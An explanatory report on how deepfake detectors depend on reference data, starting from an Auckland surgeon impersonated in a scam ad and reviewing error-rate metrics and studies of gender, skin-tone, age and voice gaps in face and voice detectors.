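# Who gets protected when AI harm detection depends on reference data

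## How detection safeguards use reference data

Synthetic media are images, videos and sound recordings that a computer model has generated or altered. Film and game studios use them openly, but they can also impersonate real people by showing them saying or doing things they never said or did. These impersonations are usually called deepfakes. According to *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), the word probably goes back to a Reddit user who shared face-swapped videos in 2017.

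Some files carry a watermark or a signed record of their origin, but as Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, the absence of a mark doesn't show whether a file is genuine or fake. A safeguard then has to compare the file with material collected beforehand, such as thousands of known fakes or a few minutes of one woman's genuine speech. This material is the safeguard's reference data, and it represents some people better than others. People it represents poorly tend to get weaker protection, and some of them also have their genuine recordings flagged as fake more often.

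In early May 2026, a member of the public sent Divya Perumal, an eye surgeon in Auckland, New Zealand, a link to a video advertisement on Facebook. In it, a deepfake with her face and voice promoted a treatment she had supposedly invented to restore eyesight, and accused her profession of hiding it. Mike McRoberts reported the case for the business outlet NBR in *Deepfake eye scam a ‘public safety risk’*; the makers of the advertisement had copied him too, for a mock news endorsement. Perumal suspects that they took their material from her clinic's YouTube channel, which has 117 educational videos according to NZ Optics' *Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*. An elderly woman with end-stage glaucoma tried to buy the product, but her bank stopped the payment. Perumal went to the police, the online-safety body Netsafe and the company hosting the web domain, but could not report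 the scam to Meta, Facebook's owner, because the advertisement had no Facebook address of its own.

Targets like her are fairly new. In 2025 Jo McClintock, president of New Zealand's diabetes society, warned in a statement on the news site Scoop that deepfakes had mostly copied celebrities until recently, but that some now copied the country's doctors.

### Five kinds of reference data

Software could have caught the Perumal advertisement, or prevented it, with any of five kinds of stored data.

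Training examples are large sets of genuine and fake items used to build a general detector, a model that estimates whether any face, video or voice is synthetic. Jia and colleagues note that such a model actually measures how closely an item resembles the forms of synthesis in its calibration data. The detector needs no data from Perumal herself, but it does need examples similar enough to her and to the output of the tool that copied her.

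A person-specific detector tests whether a clip is consistent with genuine recordings of the person it claims to show. *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that tests only whether the person on screen is the claimed one, rather than whether the clip is real or fake. The system requires at least ten genuine clips of about 30 seconds. Perumal's clinic has probably published enough clips, but many of her patients have not.

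An enrolled template is a stored description of a face or voice that its owner has deliberately supplied. Platforms use these templates for likeness matching, which searches uploads for people who have signed up. On YouTube, a creator enrols with a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, and the system then searches newly uploaded videos for that face. The system cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled.

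An image fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a known picture or video. Platforms compute the same kind of code for each upload and review or remove any upload whose code matches. This catches copies of items that somebody has already reported, but cropping or filtering a copy can prevent a match.

A name list is a list of people, usually famous, for whom a service applies a stricter rule. For instance, the operator of an image generator can refuse any request that contains a listed name, which prevents some fakes. Less well-known people, such as an Auckland eye surgeon, are unlikely to be on such a list.

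Some fake faces don't depict a real person. *Fake surgeons target those in pain with Facebook ads*, a September 2026 fact-check by George Driver for the Australian news agency AAP, traced a joint-pain product to an Auckland orthopaedic surgeon who does not exist. Nobody can enrol an invented person, record him or put him on a list, so a platform can detect this kind of advertisement only with the general detector, and with fingerprints once someone has reported a copy.

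### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually gives each item a score instead of a plain yes or no. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) write this score as a function *f*(*x*) that runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for items that are more likely to be fake. The operator picks a threshold *t*, and the system flags every item that scores above it. Person-specific detectors often score similarity to the genuine person instead, in which case the system flags items that score below the threshold.

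Two rates describe what happens at a given threshold:

detection rate = fakes flagged ÷ all fakes

false alarm rate = genuine items flagged ÷ all genuine items

Researchers also call the detection rate the true positive rate (TPR) and the false alarm rate the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a system scores four fake videos at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine videos at 0.7, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the fakes and one of the genuine videos, for a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every fake but also flags half the genuine videos. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates false alarms but misses half the fakes.

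Because so much hangs on the threshold, researchers like to have measures that do not depend on anyone's choice of one. The commonest is the AUC (the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate at every threshold). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item:

AUC = P( *f*(fake) > *f*(genuine) ), with ties counting half

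An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every fake scores higher than every genuine video. In the toy case there are 16 ways to pair a fake with a genuine video, and the fake scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is about 81%. The equal error rate, where lower is better, is the error rate at the threshold where the share of missed fakes, 1 − TPR, equals the false alarm rate. In the toy case that threshold is 0.5, and both rates are 25%.

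The AUC and equal error rate can be the same for two groups that the detector treats quite differently. Suppose eight videos from another group each score exactly 0.1 higher than the corresponding videos above, perhaps because their cameras or lighting differ from those in the training examples. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC is still 81%, and the equal error rate is still 25% if the operator raises the threshold to 0.6 for this group. But operators commonly set one threshold for everybody. At 0.5, this group's detection rate is still 75%, but its false alarm rate doubles to 50%.

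The threshold often comes from reference data too. In *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021), Trinh and Liu chose the threshold that gave the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on fakes and on genuine items) on a held-out part of a standard deepfake dataset. Cozzolino and colleagues instead fixed the false alarm rate at 10% and derived the threshold from the spread of scores among a person's genuine clips. With either method, a threshold that suits people in the reference data may not suit someone outside it.

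To compare groups, Brown and Russell use the largest difference between any two of them, once for each rate:

gap in detection rate = max |TPR of group *g* − TPR of group *h*|

gap in false alarm rate = max |FPR of group *g* − FPR of group *h*|

where *g* and *h* run over all the groups. They add worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest share of correct decisions that any group gets. A group gap needs that companion. An operator can bring a gap down to zero by serving the better-off group worse (levelling down), and the worst-group accuracy would then show no improvement.

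### A missed fake and a false accusation

A person can lose in two ways. Either a fake of them goes undetected, or a detector flags their genuine recording as fake.

A missed fake harms the person it copies and the people it deceives. Perumal could lose her reputation, and her patients could lose their money and possibly what remains of their sight. A false alarm harms someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a creator whose video a platform takes down, a bank customer who fails an identity check, or a witness whose footage an editor declines to run. In the witness's case, the audience also loses, because it never sees a true recording.

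The two also differ in how easily people notice them. A creator whose video is removed will usually find out and may be able to appeal. Someone depicted in a deepfake that the system missed may learn of it only when a stranger sends a link, as Perumal did. Complaints to a platform are therefore a poor guide to how many deepfakes it misses and who is affected.

The same group can have both problems at once, with fewer of its fakes caught and more of its genuine videos flagged. Brown and Russell also warn that attackers can look for the groups that detectors serve badly, so a gap in detection rates could lead to more fakes targeting the people with the least protection. Trinh and Liu point out that when a platform automatically screens everyone's profiles and videos, a difference of a few percentage points in false alarm rates can mean that millions more people in one group are wrongly flagged.

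In a hypothetical example, two groups each upload 10,000 videos, with 100 fakes in each batch. The platform applies the same detector at the same threshold to both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Fakes caught | 95 | 80 |
| Fakes missed | 5 | 20 |
| Genuine videos flagged | 495 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16.1% | 7.5% |
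| Accuracy | 95.0% | 89.9% |

The detection rate differs by 15 percentage points between the groups, which means four times as many missed fakes in group B. The false alarm rate differs by only 5 points, but that puts 495 more genuine videos under suspicion. The false alarm gap causes more errors than the detection gap because genuine videos outnumber fakes by 99 to 1.

The share of flags that are correct may be the most surprising row. For group A it is 95 ÷ (95 + 495), or about 16%; for group B it is 80 ÷ (80 + 990), or about 7.5%. A reviewer has to go through some six flagged videos to find one fake in group A and about 13 to find one in group B. Jia and colleagues give the general formula, in which π is the prevalence, the share of all items that are fake:

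share of flags that are correct = π × TPR ÷ ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

Their own illustration uses a much better detector, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, but at 1% prevalence only about 48% of its flags are correct. They conclude that a score can be good enough to send an item to a reviewer and still far too weak to support a public accusation. They also call accuracy on a balanced test a poor guide to deployment, and the example of groups A and B supports this. If half of each batch were fake, the same error rates would make 95% of group A's flags correct and 89% of group B's, so the detector would seem fairly reliable for both.

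A vendor's product sheet might pool the two groups and report that the detector is right on 18,490 of 20,000 videos, an accuracy of about 92%. That figure doesn't show that group B has four times the missed fakes and twice the false alarms, or that most flags in both groups are wrong. Software that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99%, without protecting anyone. On test sets made up mainly of fakes, software that flags everything scores well instead. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark for image detectors, 79% of the images are fake by design, so a model that always outputs "fake" is right 79% of the time.

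When fakes are rare, missed fakes barely lower even worst-group accuracy, which does single out group B. If the detector caught none of group B's fakes, the group's accuracy would fall only from 89.9% to 89.1%. Evaluators therefore have to read the detection rate and the false-positive rate separately for each group, at the threshold the operator uses.

### Why accuracy is only part of protection

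Coverage is the share of people in a group who would in practice have a fake of themselves found and acted on. Error rates affect coverage, but they describe only how a detector performs on the items it receives, and protection also depends on the steps before and after detection. Ho and colleagues point out that a system can identify a deepfake correctly and still intervene too late, prompt no further check, or leave the recipient's decision unchanged.

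Much of Perumal's trouble came before detection. The video ran as what she calls a dark ad, a paid advertisement that appears neither on her clinic's public pages nor in public searches, so she had little chance of finding it and testing it herself. When she did learn of it, the one company she felt could make a difference had no way to take her report. A detector with a perfect AUC would have helped her only if Meta had run it on the advertisement and acted on the result.

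Likeness matching can cover only people who have enrolled. If one in ten members of a group has enrolled, even a perfect matcher covers at most a tenth of that group.

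## Face and video detectors: training data and measured gaps

Unlike likeness matching, a general detector needs no data from the people it protects, so in principle it covers everyone, including Perumal's patients. But its reference data is other people's faces, and since about 2021 researchers have been measuring whether it works less well for people who don't look like the people in that data.

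### How a general face detector learns

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical way of preparing training data. It uses DeepSpeak, a public dataset of real and fake webcam videos of people talking and gesturing. Each of the dataset's two versions has more than ten thousand videos but only about 200 people. No one appears in both the training and test videos, because a detector could otherwise score well by remembering faces. A face-finding program crops the face out of five frames per second, up to 50 per video, which yields 380,000 training images labelled real or fake.

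The detector itself begins as a neural network that has already learned to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Richings and colleagues freeze its early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and adjust the rest on the face crops. For each crop, the network outputs a probability *p* that the face is fake. In the usual method, the training program then computes a penalty:

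penalty = −log *p* if the face is fake, or −log(1 − *p*) if it is genuine

The program changes the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this until the penalty stops decreasing for people it kept out of the training data. To judge a whole video, the detector averages its probabilities over the frames.

The network is trained without a description of what a forgery looks like, so it can rely on any pattern that separates the two labels, whether a blurred jawline or something unrelated to forgery.

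The make-up of the training set affects the result through the average. If *g* runs over the groups in the data, then

average penalty = sum over *g* of (share of images from *g*) × (average penalty in *g*)

Suppose one group supplies 2% of the images and the detector gets 20% of them wrong, against 4% for everyone else. Halving the small group's error rate would lower the overall error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the error rate for everyone else from 4% to 3% would lower it by almost one point. Training therefore favours the larger group, even though nobody intended that.

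The number of different people in the training set matters as well as the number of images. Richings and colleagues compared adapting an older deepfake detector to new kinds of fake with starting afresh from a network trained on ImageNet. Starting afresh gave better results only with about 100 people in the training set. In a set that size, a group with a 5% share has five faces. Richings and colleagues think it plausible that a small but diverse set would do better than a uniform one, but they did not measure this.

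Fakes can also teach the network the wrong signs of forgery. A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head. If a dataset's makers often pair people of different ancestry, a certain kind of face may appear in the fakes mostly on the wrong head. The network can then learn to treat the face itself as a sign of forgery and flag genuine videos of people with such faces.

### FaceForensics++ and the 2021 audit

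FaceForensics++, published in 2019, has about 1,000 genuine videos and fake versions of them made with several methods. Many researchers train their detectors on it. The dataset came without demographic labels, so Trinh and Liu had three graduate students label each person's apparent gender and race. The students agreed about 76% of the time.

By their labels, 61.7% of the genuine videos showed white people ("Caucasian" in the paper), and white women alone accounted for 36%. Fewer than 5% showed African or Indian people. Of 720 face swaps, 428 put a face on someone of a different race or gender. White women's faces were swapped onto other white women in 154 of 255 fakes. Asian women's faces were swapped onto white women in 40 of 66 fakes, and onto other Asian women in only about 7%.

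Trinh and Liu trained three detectors on this material: MesoInception4, a small network; Xception, a larger one that is still a common baseline; and Face X-Ray, which looks for the boundary where someone has blended one face into another picture. They also trained versions on extra "blended images", which a program makes by taking a face, searching 5,000 others for the one whose features line up best with it, and merging the two. The search doesn't take race or gender into account, and in a sample of a million blended images, about 65% combined faces that differed in race or gender.

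The test used two collections of genuine photographs with demographic labels, plus 40,000 fakes for each of eight groups, made by blending faces only within the same race and gender. The main result, a gap of 10.7 percentage points in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups, comes from Xception trained on FaceForensics++ alone. It misclassified 31.3% of the test images of white women and 20.6% of those of African women. If scarcity in the training set were to blame, white women should have had the lower error rate, since they are its largest group.

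Much of that gap comes from the test's mix of fakes and genuine photographs. The published rates imply that about 92% of the test images of African women were fakes, against about 72% for white women. Xception caught 81% of the fakes of African women but flagged 40% of the genuine photographs, so having few genuine photographs in the test lowered its error rate for this group. If fakes and genuine photographs counted equally, the error rates would be 29.6% for African women and 30.1% for white women. The widest gap would shrink to just under 7 points, between African men at 31% and Indian women at 25%.

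Xception trained on blended images had an AUC of 96.2% and nearly identical overall error rates for men and women (9.8% and 9.9%), but it flagged 14.0% of women's genuine photographs as fake and only 7.7% of men's. Its false alarm rate was 22.4% for Asian women, more than three times the 6.8% for white men. Its detection rate was lowest for African men, at 84.6%, compared with 93.0% for Indian women. All three detectors trained on blended images had the highest false alarm rate for Asian women and the lowest detection rate for African men.

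Trinh and Liu suspect that mismatched swaps caused the gap, and the false alarms for Asian women fit that explanation. But FaceForensics++ also contains mismatched swaps, and Xception trained on it alone flagged Asian women (28.7%) about as often as white men (27.6%). The gap appeared when blended images were added to the training set. The program can produce these images by the million, and a network may need that many to learn the wrong pattern, or something else about blending may be responsible. Trinh and Liu acknowledge that they could not identify the exact source.

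Their detection rates also need some caution, because the test fakes were made with the same blending process as the extra training images, and an actual scam video may look quite different. The false alarm rates don't have this problem, since they come from real photographs.

### Fourteen groups in 2026

In June 2026, Brown and Russell tested two detectors, Xception and MobileNetV3-Small (a compact network designed for phones), before applying their own corrections. They divided faces into 14 groups by combining two genders with seven ethnicities. Every detector used a threshold of 0.5.

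In their easier test, they trained and tested the detectors on OpenForensics, a large collection of pictures with several faces in cluttered everyday scenes. For the harder one, they trained the detectors on four of the forgery methods in FaceForensics++ and tested them on a fifth, Face2Face, which transfers one person's facial expressions to another. They picked Face2Face because it was the hardest case in their pilot runs, so the results are closer to a worst case than an average.

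| Detector and test | AUC | Accuracy | Gap in detection rate | Gap in false alarm rate | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, familiar fakes | 99.0% | 94.9% | 15.4 points | 5.3 points | 92.9% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, familiar fakes | 98.5% | 92.9% | 15.8 points | 5.7 points | 91.7% |
| Xception, unfamiliar method | 58.1% | 41.4% | 23.7 points | 34.6 points | 31.1% |
| MobileNetV3-Small, unfamiliar method | 52.4% | 47.8% | 42.4 points | 65.0 points | 27.8% |

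On familiar fakes, Xception is right about 95% of the time overall and 92.9% of the time for its worst-served group, so a buyer might see no problem. But the gaps between groups are about as large as in the earlier hypothetical example, where group B had four times as many missed fakes as group A. Unlike in that example, the group with the fewest fakes caught need not be the one with the most false alarms. Brown and Russell publish only the difference between the highest and lowest groups, so readers can't tell which groups those are.

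Both detectors do worse than chance on the unfamiliar method. Unfamiliar fakes lower detection for everyone. Richings and colleagues trained a detector on the first version of DeepSpeak and tested it on the second, whose fakes came from tools about six months newer. Its detection rate fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. Brown and Russell's results suggest that as a detector fails, its performance also becomes erratic between groups. However, the two halves of the table differ in more than the forgery method, since one uses crowded scenes and the other uses videos from FaceForensics++.

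A best-minus-worst gap over 14 groups is also larger than zero even when the detector treats all 14 alike. Suppose the true detection rate is 90% for every group and the test has 100 fakes of each. The measured rate for a group will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 3 percentage points

The highest and lowest of 14 such measurements differ by about 3.4 standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce an expected gap of about 10 points. With 1,000 fakes per group, the expected gap would be about 3 points.

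Brown and Russell do not report how many images each group had. For Xception on the unfamiliar method, they list the worst-group accuracy of the original detector and several modified versions. Six of these figures, from 18.03% to 34.43%, are multiples of 1/61 after rounding, so the worst-served group most likely had only 61 images. At that size, an accuracy of 31% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and more if several of the images are frames from one video. The gaps of 24 and 35 points are therefore decent evidence that the detector is unreliable, but they don't reliably measure how much any particular group loses.

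The gaps on familiar fakes look steadier because two networks produced nearly the same figures. But both were tested on the same images, so one small, difficult group could explain both results. Publishing the group sizes and an error bar for each rate would settle this.

### AI-Face and its guessed labels

A much larger test avoids some of these problems. For *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) assembled about 1.25 million fake and 400,000 genuine face images. The fakes come from 37 generation methods, including face swaps and diffusion models, which most current image generators use. The researchers trained 12 detectors on four fifths of the images and tested them on the rest. Ten had an AUC above 98%.

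Lin and colleagues compare groups by measuring the gaps in detection rate and false alarm rate and reporting the larger one. For Xception, that gap was 4.0 points between men and women, 8.8 points among light, medium and dark skin, and 27.9 points among five age groups. Across all 12 detectors, which were trained on the same images, the age gap ranged from 5.4 to 47.5 points, so the choice of network mattered a great deal.

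The three lightest of the ten skin tones on Lin and colleagues' scale make up just under 1% of the images in their collection, and the detectors flagged genuine light-skinned faces as fake more often than others. Lin and colleagues attribute this to scarcity. That seems reasonable, but scarcity can't be the only cause, because women make up about half of the collection and the detectors consistently flagged their genuine faces more often than men's. When Lin and colleagues trained the detectors on growing fractions of the collection, AUC generally rose, but for two detectors the gaps between groups were widest near the full size. For most of the 12 detectors, the widest gaps were on faces generated by diffusion models.

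All of this depends on knowing which group each face belongs to, which is unknown for most of the images. Lin and colleagues estimated skin tone with a program that matches the skin's dominant colour to the nearest tone on the scale. For gender and age, they trained classifiers on photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, using profile information as labels. Brown and Russell also used a classifier, FairFace, and took its top prediction for each face.

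Lin and colleagues checked their labels by asking three people to judge samples of the images and taking the majority view. On random samples, the automatic gender labels matched the majority view 91% to 92% of the time. On images chosen because an older set of labels disagreed, the age labels matched it 86% of the time in one sample and 77% in another. An artificial face has no true age or ancestry, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such faces are often too ambiguous to label.

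Wrong group labels usually make a gap look smaller than it is, especially when one group is small. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fakes of 10,000 people in a large group and 80% of the fakes of 1,000 people in a small one. If a classifier puts one person in ten in the wrong group, the people labelled as the small group will include 900 who belong there and 1,000 who don't. The measured detection rates will be about 95% and 88%, so a true gap of 15 points will be measured as about 7.

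The labels can also mislead in the other direction. A program that reads skin tone from pixels will tend to classify a light-skinned person in a dim room as dark-skinned. If dim lighting also makes the detector less accurate, the measured gap between skin tones will be partly due to lighting.

Lin and colleagues did run one test with better labels, using Casual Conversations v2, a dataset of real people who stated their own gender. It has no fakes, so every error is a false alarm. Xception flagged 13.5% of the faces, with a gap of 1.0 point between men and women. UnivFD, a detector built on a general-purpose image model, had one of the smallest skin-tone gaps on AI-Face, but it flagged 32% of the faces in this test and had the widest gender gap of the 12 detectors, at 7.6 points. A detector may therefore look fair on one dataset only because it suits that dataset.

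### Children and older people

The wide age gaps in AI-Face are less surprising given who appears in the older datasets. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (Joshi, August 2025) used software to estimate the ages of people in FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, a dataset of celebrity face swaps. Of 989 genuine FaceForensics++ videos, four showed someone over 50 and none showed anyone under 19. Celeb-DF had one person over 50 among 586 genuine videos. Neither dataset had any fakes of people in those age groups. Software can misjudge someone's age by several years, but errors of that size would not account for such a large imbalance.

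Joshi then built a dataset with equal numbers of genuine items in five age bands by adding new face swaps and photographs from UTKFace, a labelled photo collection. Detectors trained on FaceForensics++ alone had an AUC of 99.99% on the same kind of material and 85% to 88% on the new dataset. The drop can't be attributed to the missing ages alone, because the new fakes also came from a different face-swapping program, and an unfamiliar program would lower the score by itself.

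After training on the new dataset, the detectors scored above 99% in every age band. These scores are hard to interpret because, for people under 19, all the genuine examples are photographs from UTKFace, while the fakes are videos. A detector could tell the two apart by recognizing which collection an image came from, without learning anything about forgery. Consistent with this, Xception's AUC was highest for children, teenagers and people over 50, whose genuine examples are nearly all from UTKFace. The reported equal error rate of 100% for children under 10 is impossible given the reported AUC of 99.99%.

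The shortage of old and young faces in these datasets is well documented, but the harm it does is much less so. The shortage matters for cases like Perumal's because a scam for an eye treatment will probably use the face of an established doctor, many of whom are over 50.

### A fairness prize for flagging everything

In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition on fairness in AI face detection. According to NeurIPS's *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, teams trained their detectors on AI-Face and the organisers tested them on PDID, a collection of deepfakes from real incidents. *Improving Fairness Generalization in AI Face Detection* explains that the organisers wanted this test because researchers made most of the AI-Face fakes in laboratories, whereas real ones come from unknown people who may combine several tools, and their picture quality varies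 more.

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* that more than 64 teams registered and 11 beat the baseline. The scoring covered four fairness measures across six groups defined by gender and skin tone. As in AI-Face itself, automated tools supplied every demographic label in the training data, according to the competition's *Submission Requirements*.

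AlphaGalileo's press release on the results, *Fairness or folly?* (2026), reports that the top two teams earned near-perfect fairness scores by classifying every image as fake. A detector that does this has a 100% detection rate and a 100% false alarm rate for every group, so the gaps between groups are zero for both rates. This approach was 50% accurate. It is an extreme case of levelling down, since the groups are equal only because every genuine picture is rejected.

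Hu and colleagues also credit the top-ranked entry with strong fairness improvements, which they attribute to carefully selecting training data and combining several networks. If that entry was one of the two that flagged everything, as the press release implies, its fairness score is not evidence that those techniques work. The competition shows that a useless detector can easily score well when an evaluation reports gaps in error rates but not the rates themselves. The organisers reach a similar conclusion and propose that teams report several combinations of accuracy and fairness.

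### Which groups fare worst

Under-represented people do not always fare worst, and studies using the same dataset disagree about which group does. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) used the same AI-Face test images as Lin and colleagues to re-test ten of the detectors they had released. The detectors most often mistook genuine faces for fakes when the person had dark skin, at rates of up to 33% for one network, EfficientNet-B4. Lin and colleagues had found the most false alarms for light skin.

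The two papers can't both be right about the same detectors and images. The newer paper is also internally inconsistent. It reports a 24.1-point spread in EfficientNet-B4's false alarm rate across the six groups of gender and skin tone, but lists 17.6 points as the wider of that network's two gaps across the same groups. One of the papers may have attached the skin-tone codes in the wrong order, which would label light skin as dark. Until someone checks, AI-Face is weak evidence for either claim.

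Very small groups also make the gaps hard to interpret. Ezeakunne and colleagues scored the detectors separately on the part of AI-Face that comes from Celeb-DF. The widest gap was 87.5 points for three of the ten detectors, and 37.5 and 12.5 points for two others. These are all multiples of one eighth, so one group probably had only eight genuine images, in a test set of at least 8,000. A single image would then move the result by 12.5 points.

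*Bias-free?* (Panda, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic bias. The study tested detectors on real photographs from balanced collections and on synthetic images from recent generators. Other researchers had trained the detectors on various datasets. Accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are correct) differed only slightly between ages, ethnicities and genders.

Differences between the fakes may explain part of the disagreement. Panda and colleagues used images generated by a model, which don't have the mismatch between face and head found in FaceForensics++. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because most detectors in AI-Face had their widest gaps on diffusion images, which are also fully or partly generated. The detectors differ as well. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on a collection with very few light-skinned faces, and a gap caused by one training set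 may not appear in a detector trained on another.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In Trinh and Liu's test, accuracy differed only slightly between men and women, but the gap in false alarms was wide.

The best-supported finding is that detectors tend to have a higher false alarm rate for women than for men. This was true of four of the five trained detectors in the 2021 audit and all 12 in AI-Face, even though the two projects used different photographs, different labels and mostly different networks. Women were a majority in the genuine videos of FaceForensics++ and about half of AI-Face, so collecting more pictures of women would probably not close the gap.

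## Voice detectors: gender, language, accent and age

The advertisement that copied Perumal's face also copied her voice, and a platform can test a soundtrack without looking at the picture. Like face detectors, voice detectors learn from recordings of other people. Many also build on a large speech model trained earlier for other purposes, so a group can be missing from both sets of training data.

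### From sound to score

*What You Train Is What You Get* (Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical voice detector. Software trims or repeats each recording to make it about four seconds long, then passes it to a front end, a model that turns sound into numbers. This front end is WavLM-Base+, which learned from 94,000 hours of unlabelled speech by predicting hidden stretches of it. For every 20 milliseconds of speech, it outputs 768 numbers that reflect the speaker's pitch, the resonances of the throat and mouth, and speaking style. Four seconds of speech become a grid of 201 rows and 768 columns. A smaller network, the back end, turns this grid into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic. Developers train the back end, and sometimes adjust the front end, on recordings labelled genuine or fake.

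Some front ends need no pretraining. A log-spectrogram, for example, is a chart of a sound's energy at each frequency over time, and software computes it with a fixed formula.

In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) trained 96 detectors, one for each combination of four front ends, four back ends and six labelled corpora. They trained each one three times and tested it on 13 datasets. The labelled corpus made the largest difference. Average equal error rates ranged from 22.3% for the best corpus to 50.8% for the worst, which is no better than guessing. They ranged from 25.5% to 33.6% across front ends and only from 30.3% to 31.1% across back ends.

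### A gender gap that changes direction

El Kheir and colleagues then compared results for women and men, using strong detectors trained on two of the six corpora, ASVspoof 2019 and CodecFake. ASVspoof 2019 is the standard English benchmark, with fakes from the speech generators of its time. The fakes in CodecFake come from neural codecs, which compress speech into a string of codes and rebuild the sound from them, as many newer speech generators do. They tested the detectors on six pooled datasets, including the test portions of both corpora. The table gives equal error rates in per cent, and the gap is women's rate minus men's, computed before rounding.

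| Front end and back end | ASVspoof 2019: women | Men | Gap | CodecFake: women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, AASIST | 58.4 | 57.8 | +0.5 | 13.5 | 18.2 | −4.7 |
| HuBERT, AASIST | 44.7 | 32.1 | +12.6 | 13.4 | 15.5 | −2.1 |
| Wav2Vec2, AASIST | 25.7 | 18.3 | +7.5 | 14.2 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| WavLM, AASIST | 45.5 | 34.7 | +10.8 | 17.1 | 17.4 | −0.3 |
| Wav2Vec2, TCM | 27.5 | 20.0 | +7.4 | | | |
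| Wav2Vec2, MLP | | | | 16.4 | 16.8 | −0.4 |

All five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 have a higher error rate for women than for men, though the one with the smallest gap, 0.5 points, does worse than guessing for both. All five trained on CodecFake, where about 81% of the utterances are female, have a higher error rate for men. El Kheir and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the gap is gender imbalance in the training data, not detector design.

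Four of the designs appear in both halves of the table, and the gender gap reversed between corpora for all four. If one of them were inherently worse at judging women's voices, a different corpus might shrink its gap but would be unlikely to reverse it. Error rates fell for both men and women with each of these designs, but they fell further for women.

However, the pooled test may exaggerate the reversal, because the two corpora differ in more than gender. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 have an average error rate of 44.9% on CodecFake's test recordings, against 8.6% for those trained on CodecFake. If women also dominate those test recordings, the recordings make up a larger share of the women's results than of the men's. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 would then look worse for women, and those trained on CodecFake better, even if gender had no effect on either. El Kheir and colleagues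 also give no count of women and men in ASVspoof 2019, so gender imbalance in the training data explains at most the results for detectors trained on CodecFake.

The July 2026 study by Fursule and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only the training mix. It uses ASVspoof 5, a newer English corpus with 32 methods of making or disguising fakes. The researchers trained a separate detector for each method on each of nine mixes, from women only to men only. With a few more that used log-spectrograms, they trained 384 detectors. In 31 of the 32 methods, the gender with less training data had the higher error rate. When they trained WavLM detectors on all the women's recordings and a quarter of the men's, the error rate was 1.2% for women and 3.2% for men. The gap fell to 1.0 points with half of the men's recordings and 0.4 with three quarters. When they instead used all the men's recordings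 and the same fractions of the women's, women had the higher error rate, by 2.1, 1.2 and 0.6 points. This is much better evidence that the make-up of the training data matters, at least for the kinds of fakes that the detector was trained on.

The gap also depended on the tool used to make the fakes. It averaged 6.8 points for a pretrained version of the speech generator YourTTS and 0.03 points for a version trained from scratch.

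Fursule and colleagues argue that balanced training data largely fixes gender bias in log-spectrogram detectors but leaves WavLM's mostly intact, because WavLM picked up gender cues in pretraining. Their results for fakes made by methods included in the training data don't really support this. WavLM's gender gap fell from 1.92 points when trained only on women to 0.27 when trained on all the recordings of both genders (86%), and the log-spectrogram detector's fell from 0.64 to 0.06 (90%). The argument is stronger for fakes made by methods not included in the training data, where balancing the data cut the log-spectrogram detector's gap from 0.94 to 0.21 points but WavLM's only from 1.59 to 1.49.

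Error rates on those unfamiliar fakes were above 30% for both genders, so neither detector would protect anyone very well. Two of the training mixes with more women than men disadvantaged women on these fakes, although they had disadvantaged men on familiar ones. A scammer may well use an unfamiliar tool, and then the training mix doesn't reliably predict which gender is worse off. The low error rates on familiar fakes are probably underestimates, since the same speakers are likely to appear in both the training and test recordings.

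*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, trained five detectors on the official version of ASVspoof 5, which is nearly balanced by gender. Error rates still differed between men and women, and the direction of the gap depended on the detector. AASIST reportedly flagged 35.8% of men's genuine recordings as fake and 27.9% of women's. A detector that used CQT, a kind of spectrogram with a musical frequency scale, reportedly flagged 27.1% of men's and 35.7% of women's.

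Those figures can't all be false alarm rates. For women's voices, the CQT detector reportedly flagged 47.4% of fakes, 35.7% of genuine recordings and 38.0% of everything. The last figure has to be a weighted average of the other two:

38.0 ≈ 0.2 × 47.4 + 0.8 × 35.7

So only about 20% of the test recordings would be fakes, while the same calculation for AASIST on the same test gives more than 80%. Fakes far outnumber genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5, so the results for CQT and the three other detectors with the same back end probably have the two classes swapped. If so, the 27.1% and 35.7% are rates of missed fakes. The study still shows that near-balanced training data can leave a gap of about eight percentage points between men and women, but it doesn't reliably show which kind of error affects each gender.

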